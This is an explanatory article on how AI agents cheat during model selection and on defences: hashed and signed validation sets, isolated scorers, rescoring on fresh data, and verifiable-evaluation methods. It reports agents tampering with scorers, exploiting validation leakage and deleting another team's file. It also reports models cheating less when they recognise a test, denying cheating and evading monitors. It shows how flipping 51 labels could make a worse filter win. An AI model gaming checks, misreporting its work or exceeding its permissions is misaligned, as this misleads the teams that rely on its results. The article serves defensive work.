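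Gray Swan's measure is also broader than tampering with a scorer. It includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries that an agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. A model could avoid such behaviour and still exploit leakage in a validation set. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

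Other tests give different results from the tracker for the same models. Gray Swan found a cheating rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10% and 30% respectively on a different benchmark, which is still under development. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a model's cheating rate on a test may be low partly because the model recognises the test, and its rate in ordinary work could be higher.

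Hu and colleagues warn that when developers penalise the reward hacking that monitors detect during training, models can learn to cheat in ways the monitors miss. They propose confining what a model learns from detected cases to a separate set of parameters, then deleting those parameters after training. This worked in their experiments, even against some cheating the monitors couldn't detect, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

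Results from earlier in 2026 were just as mixed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping checks or tampering with evaluation functions. The lowest rate of taking these shortcuts was 0%. Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A model's cheating rate on one benchmark evidently doesn't carry over to another, so a team can't use it to predict what an agent will do in the team's own workspace.

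Even a 0.8% cheating rate can be too high for model selection, because the team keeps the candidate with the best score. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent attempts, has a 0.8% chance of cheating in each, and scores higher by cheating than it ever does honestly. The chance that it cheats at least once, and that a cheating candidate is therefore selected, is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. With 400 attempts, the chance is about 96%.

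## Provenance, split isolation and independent checks as defences

A team that can't trust every agent can still set up the search so that cheating leaves evidence or gains nothing. The main defences are to record the held-out data before the search begins, keep the data and the scorer away from the builders, and check the leading candidates on emails not used in the search.

### Signing the data before training

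The hashes that protect images in web datasets can also protect a whole validation set. They work because nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash, at least with a modern hash function such as SHA-256. The spam team needs a *custodian*, someone who doesn't build candidates, to do the following:

1. For each email xᵢ with label yᵢ, draw a secret random number rᵢ and compute hᵢ = H(xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ), where H is the hash function.
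2. Put the hashes in a fixed order and hash the whole list, which gives a single value, the *root hash*.
3. Sign and date the root hash before anyone trains a candidate, and give copies to people outside the team.
4. Recompute everything before each scoring run, and stop if the root hash has changed.

If someone then flips 51 labels, the root hash changes, and the 51 changed hashes in the list show which emails to check. Deleting emails also changes the root hash, even if every remaining label is correct. Without the random numbers, an engineer who had an email and its hash could discover the label by trying "spam" and "legitimate" to see which one matched.

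The timing of the custodian's signature matters as much as the hashes, because 51 flips were enough to make filter B win only if the adversary knew where A and B disagreed. If the custodian signs before the candidates exist, an adversary who wants to go unnoticed must tamper without knowing where the candidates will disagree. This protection is weaker if the adversary can predict the candidates, perhaps because the team always starts from the same two designs.

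Signing thus protects the labels and the choice of emails against later changes, but it doesn't correct labels that were already wrong or protect against a dishonest custodian. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, a signature ties a claim to the identity of whoever makes it. The claim can be about a file's hash, the data a model came from, or its score on a benchmark. If the claim is found to be false, others can stop trusting that signer. CoSAI also warns that an insider can tamper with a model between training and publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible.

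A log of where each email came from and who labelled it makes the signature more useful. When a spot check finds a wrong label, the team can look up who supplied it and recheck that person's other labels.

Hashing a validation set takes very little computing time. In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) hashed and described 9.92 gigabytes of hospital records in 13.3 seconds on a laptop. Most of the work is guarding the signing keys and handling legitimate corrections. A custodian who fixes a label has to sign a new version, and the team then has to rescore every candidate on it, since scores from different versions aren't comparable.

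### What current standards cover

Industry has so far applied signatures mainly to models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which a single signature covers a list of the hashes of every file in a model. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. In model selection, the signature shows that the model a company deploys is the one it selected.

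The format can list datasets among a model's files, but support for signing datasets on their own was still only planned in July 2026. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's work on AI, said so on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). The change should be small, because the software treats a model as a folder of files and only the description of the folder has to differ. Signed statements of benchmark scores were also planned. One proposal was to keep all the statements about a model in a single file, one per line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. A company could do this to hide a bad score.

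Maruseac also warned about insiders, citing interns who had sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering a saved copy of a model. Training then restarted from the damaged copy and produced a less accurate model. A signature on the saved copy would have exposed the change, unless the saboteur could also sign it.

The most common standard for datasets is Croissant, a format for machine-readable descriptions. Under MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), a description can identify the records in the training, validation and test sets, the source of the data, and the SHA-256 hash of each file. The hashes are optional, but MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with numbered versions and advises against them for files that are still changing. The two hashes in the specification's opening example are half the length of a real SHA-256 hash, so a program that checked them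 would reject both files.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires a Croissant description with every new dataset. Al Attrach and colleagues could retrieve one for 426 of the 497 papers in its 2025 datasets track, but these descriptions don't necessarily contain usable hashes. When the researchers uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle, Hugging Face's automatic description had a placeholder where the hashes should be. Kaggle's had a single hash for the whole archive, made with MD5, an older function that lets a dishonest publisher prepare two different archives with the same hash. Even a good hash gives little protection if it is stored beside the data, because whoever alters the data can alter the hash too. The team therefore needs its own copy of the hash, or a signed one.

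The most detailed official advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed, append-only ledger. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and an organisation should check the database's certificate at the start of every training run and abort the run if the check fails.

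Nearly all of this would work for validation data, but the agencies wrote it with training in mind. Their advice on signatures covers data used in training, fine-tuning and other processes "that affect model parameters". Validation data affects which candidate the team keeps, but not any candidate's parameters, so a company could follow the advice and still leave its validation labels unsigned. The NSA and its partners also concede that some of their measures depend on trusted curators who can recognise a malicious edit, and that subtle edits may look valid to people.

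### Keeping the data and scorer out of reach

Signatures don't stop anyone from reading the validation emails, so the team also needs split isolation. It has to prepare the data first, because a locked split can still contain copies of training examples. The custodian removes exact duplicates by comparing hashes, and near-duplicates by clustering or approximate matching, both of which the NSA and its partners suggest. The custodian then groups related emails, such as all those from one sender or one mass mailing, and assigns each whole group to training, validation or test. These steps would have removed two of BaitBench's three shortcuts, near-duplicates and entity overlap. They are less effective against deliberately reworded text, since the backdoors that Wu and colleagues planted survived a filter that removed training examples too similar to the test set.

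The custodian then signs the split and moves the validation emails to a machine that the builders can't log in to. Builders submit each candidate as a file, and the scoring machine runs it with code they can't change. The table shows who needs access to what.

| | Builders and their agents | Custodian | Scoring machine | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training emails | Read and write | Read, to find duplicates | None | Read |
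| Validation emails and labels | None | Read; write only by signing a new version | Read | Read |
| Scorer code | Read | Read; write only with a second person's approval | Read | Read |
| Candidate files | Write until submission | None | Read | Read |
| Log of scores | Read | Read | Add entries | Read |

Builders can't write to anything that decides the result. The custodian can, but has no candidate model of their own. The auditor can recompute any score but can't change it.

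A candidate file may be an attack. Some models come in Python's pickle format, which can run commands as soon as a program opens the file, and CoSAI mentions a ban on pickle files as a rule that model users might adopt. The scoring machine should also run each candidate without network access, in a fresh environment that it deletes afterwards. It should show the candidate only the emails and let a separate program compare the predictions with the labels. Hostile code inside a candidate then can't read the labels or send the emails out.

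Isolation protects two of the assumptions behind the clean bound, that the candidates don't depend on the validation emails and that the scorer reports accurately. Builders still learn something from every score, the problem that Thresholdout and the Ladder address. Isolation also fails if the validation emails are available elsewhere, such as in a public archive that an agent can search.

Isolating the validation set also slows work, as Atinafu and Cohen's experiment showed. A larger drawback for most teams is that builders can't look at the emails their filter got wrong, which is often how they find out what to fix. The team can give them a separate labelled set for this and use the isolated set only to choose between filters, but it then has to label more emails.

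### Rescoring the finalists on fresh data

The builders can't tamper with data that nobody has collected yet. After the search, the team can gather new emails from another source, have different people label them, and rescore the two or three leading candidates. This tests all four assumptions together, because a candidate that won through leaked emails, altered labels or a dishonest scorer should lose its advantage on the new set.

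The finalists in this example are filters A and B from earlier, with true errors of 5% and 6%. B leads on validation because someone flipped 51 labels. A alone errs on 1% of emails and B alone on 2%, so exactly one filter is wrong on 3%. Each fresh email scores +1 if only B is wrong, −1 if only A is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01, which is the gap between their error rates, and the variance is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299. With n = 2,000 emails, the standard error is √(0.0299/2,000), or about 0.39 percentage points, so the true gap is about 2.6 standard errors. A will come out ahead about 99.5% of the time, and by a statistically significant margin about 74% of the time.

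Testing both filters on the same emails makes the comparison more precise. If the team scored A on one fresh set of 2,000 emails and B on another, the standard error of the gap would be 0.72 points, and the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors.

For this check, the team needs to label only the emails on which filters A and B disagree, about 60 of the 2,000. A spam filter gives one of two answers, so when A and B agree on an email, they are both right or both wrong, and the correct label can't affect the gap. If three people each spend 20 seconds on an email, the labelling takes one hour of work in total instead of 33. The table shows how many emails the team needs for an 80% chance of a significant result, if the filters always disagree on 3% of them.

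| True gap (points) | Fresh emails | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2,300 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 9,400 | 280 |
| 0.2 | 59,000 | 1,800 |

The shortcut measures only the difference between the filters. To estimate how often the winner will err, the team still needs labels for a random sample of all the emails. The people who label the disagreements shouldn't know which filter gave which answer.

The same method makes tampering with the original set easier to find. The 51 flipped labels are all among the 300 validation emails on which A and B disagree, so relabelling those 300 would find them all, while relabelling 300 emails at random would find one or two. Relabelling the disagreements is a good first step whenever the fresh result contradicts the validation result, but it can't reveal deleted emails. The team needs the signed list to find those.

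A second source has its own errors. The new mail may differ from the mail the filter will handle, so a reversal in the filters' ranking doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the validation set. The team should pay more attention to the ranking than to the error rates, since ImageNet models retested on new images kept their ranking better than their error rates. If the new labellers follow the same mistaken instructions as the old ones, the same wrong filter will score best on both sets. Like any test set, the new set can be used only once.

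### Proving a score to outsiders

All of these checks require someone with access to both the candidate models and the data. That may be impossible when a company won't release its model and an outside tester won't release its questions. Two methods let people verify a score without full access to both the model and the questions.

The first is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a reader verify that a statement is true without learning the secret it depends on. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to benchmark scores. The company translates its model into a long list of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation was carried out correctly. It then runs the model on each test example and computes a short proof that parameters with a particular hash produce that output from that input. Readers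 check the proofs, confirm that the hash is the same in all of them, and compare the outputs with the correct labels. The company can add a proof that reveals only the final accuracy. Later, a customer can demand a proof for one of the model's answers, which would expose a company that had switched to a cheaper model.

Checking a proof took less than three seconds in every case South and colleagues measured, but producing one was slow. The last column of the table shows their times multiplied by 10,000, which is how long a validation set of that size would take if the proofs ran one after another.

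| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one prediction | Size of the file needed to make proofs | Time for 10,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 14 MB | 50 minutes |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB | 9 hours |
| Small recurrent network | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB | 4 days |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 219 GB | 322 days |

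Each prediction by the language model is a single token, or piece of a word. The proofs can run in parallel, and these figures are from 2024, but commercial language models have billions of parameters.

The second method relies on special hardware. An *enclave* is a shielded part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Its chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement identifying exactly which program the enclave has loaded. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to run a tester's test on a company's model. Both sides check the signed statement, then the company sends in its model and the tester sends in the test, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so neither side's code can interfere with the measurement. It then publishes the score, signed together with the hashes of the model, the test code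 and the test data.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an enclave, a far larger model than the 2024 proofs could handle. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor. They report the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor, but their own results give that ratio for the ordinary processor and about 48 times for the enclave. At these rates, a test with 3 million tokens would cost $174 and take 19 days on one enclave machine, compared with $3.60 and four hours on the graphics processor. They expect an enclave with a graphics processor to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they haven't built one.

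The model also had to be compressed to fit in limited memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the full version scored 58.9% in a separate setup, so a signed score for the compressed model is a poor guide to the full one. Everyone has to trust the chip's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a score harder to fake, but would give thieves more chances to steal the model or the questions.

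Both methods protect only one of the four assumptions, that the scorer reports accurately. If someone flips 51 labels before the test, the company can still produce a valid proof that B beat A. It can also produce a valid proof for a model that trained on the test questions, or for the luckiest of a thousand candidates. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Comparing the dataset's hash with one that a custodian signed before training would at least rule out changes made to the labels after the signing.

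A proof for the winner alone isn't enough for model selection either. The clean bound relies on the winner having a lower validation error than the best candidate, so an adversary can also cheat by overstating the best candidate's error. Every candidate therefore needs a proof, which multiplies the computation by the number of candidates. A team that trusts its own custodian can get the same assurance with much less computation by rerunning the scorer on a second machine.

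### Secrecy against inspection

Isolating a validation set so that nobody can read it also prevents anyone from finding its mistakes. The test sets that Northcutt and colleagues checked were public, which let them estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. But public access also lets anyone train on those test sets or work out which labels to attack.

FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI, instead kept its problems hidden. Wu and colleagues cite it as an example of the trouble secrecy can cause. After OpenAI announced its model's score, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test's creation. Critics objected that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about the funding, and that a company with access to the problems was reporting its own score on them. Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that it should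 have been more open. It said OpenAI could see much of the material but had verbally agreed not to train on it, and that Epoch AI was withholding a further set of problems to check the results itself.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a promise not to train on the problems is a weaker safeguard than having no access to them, since a company could keep that promise and still inflate its score by using the problems to choose between versions of its model. The separate set that Epoch AI described is the right remedy, as long as the company can't see it and Epoch AI does the scoring.

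Epoch AI later corrected some of the problems after an internal review found errors in them. Only the people who hold a hidden set can check it, so outsiders have to take the corrections on trust. An auditor with read access and no stake in any candidate would help. The organisers could also publish each set once they have finished with it and draw a new one for the next round, much as the speech tests of the 1980s used fresh sentences each year, though they would have to pay for new labels every time. Readers would find errors in a published set too late to affect the original choice, but the team could rescore the old candidates on the corrected labels and see whether the same one still wins.
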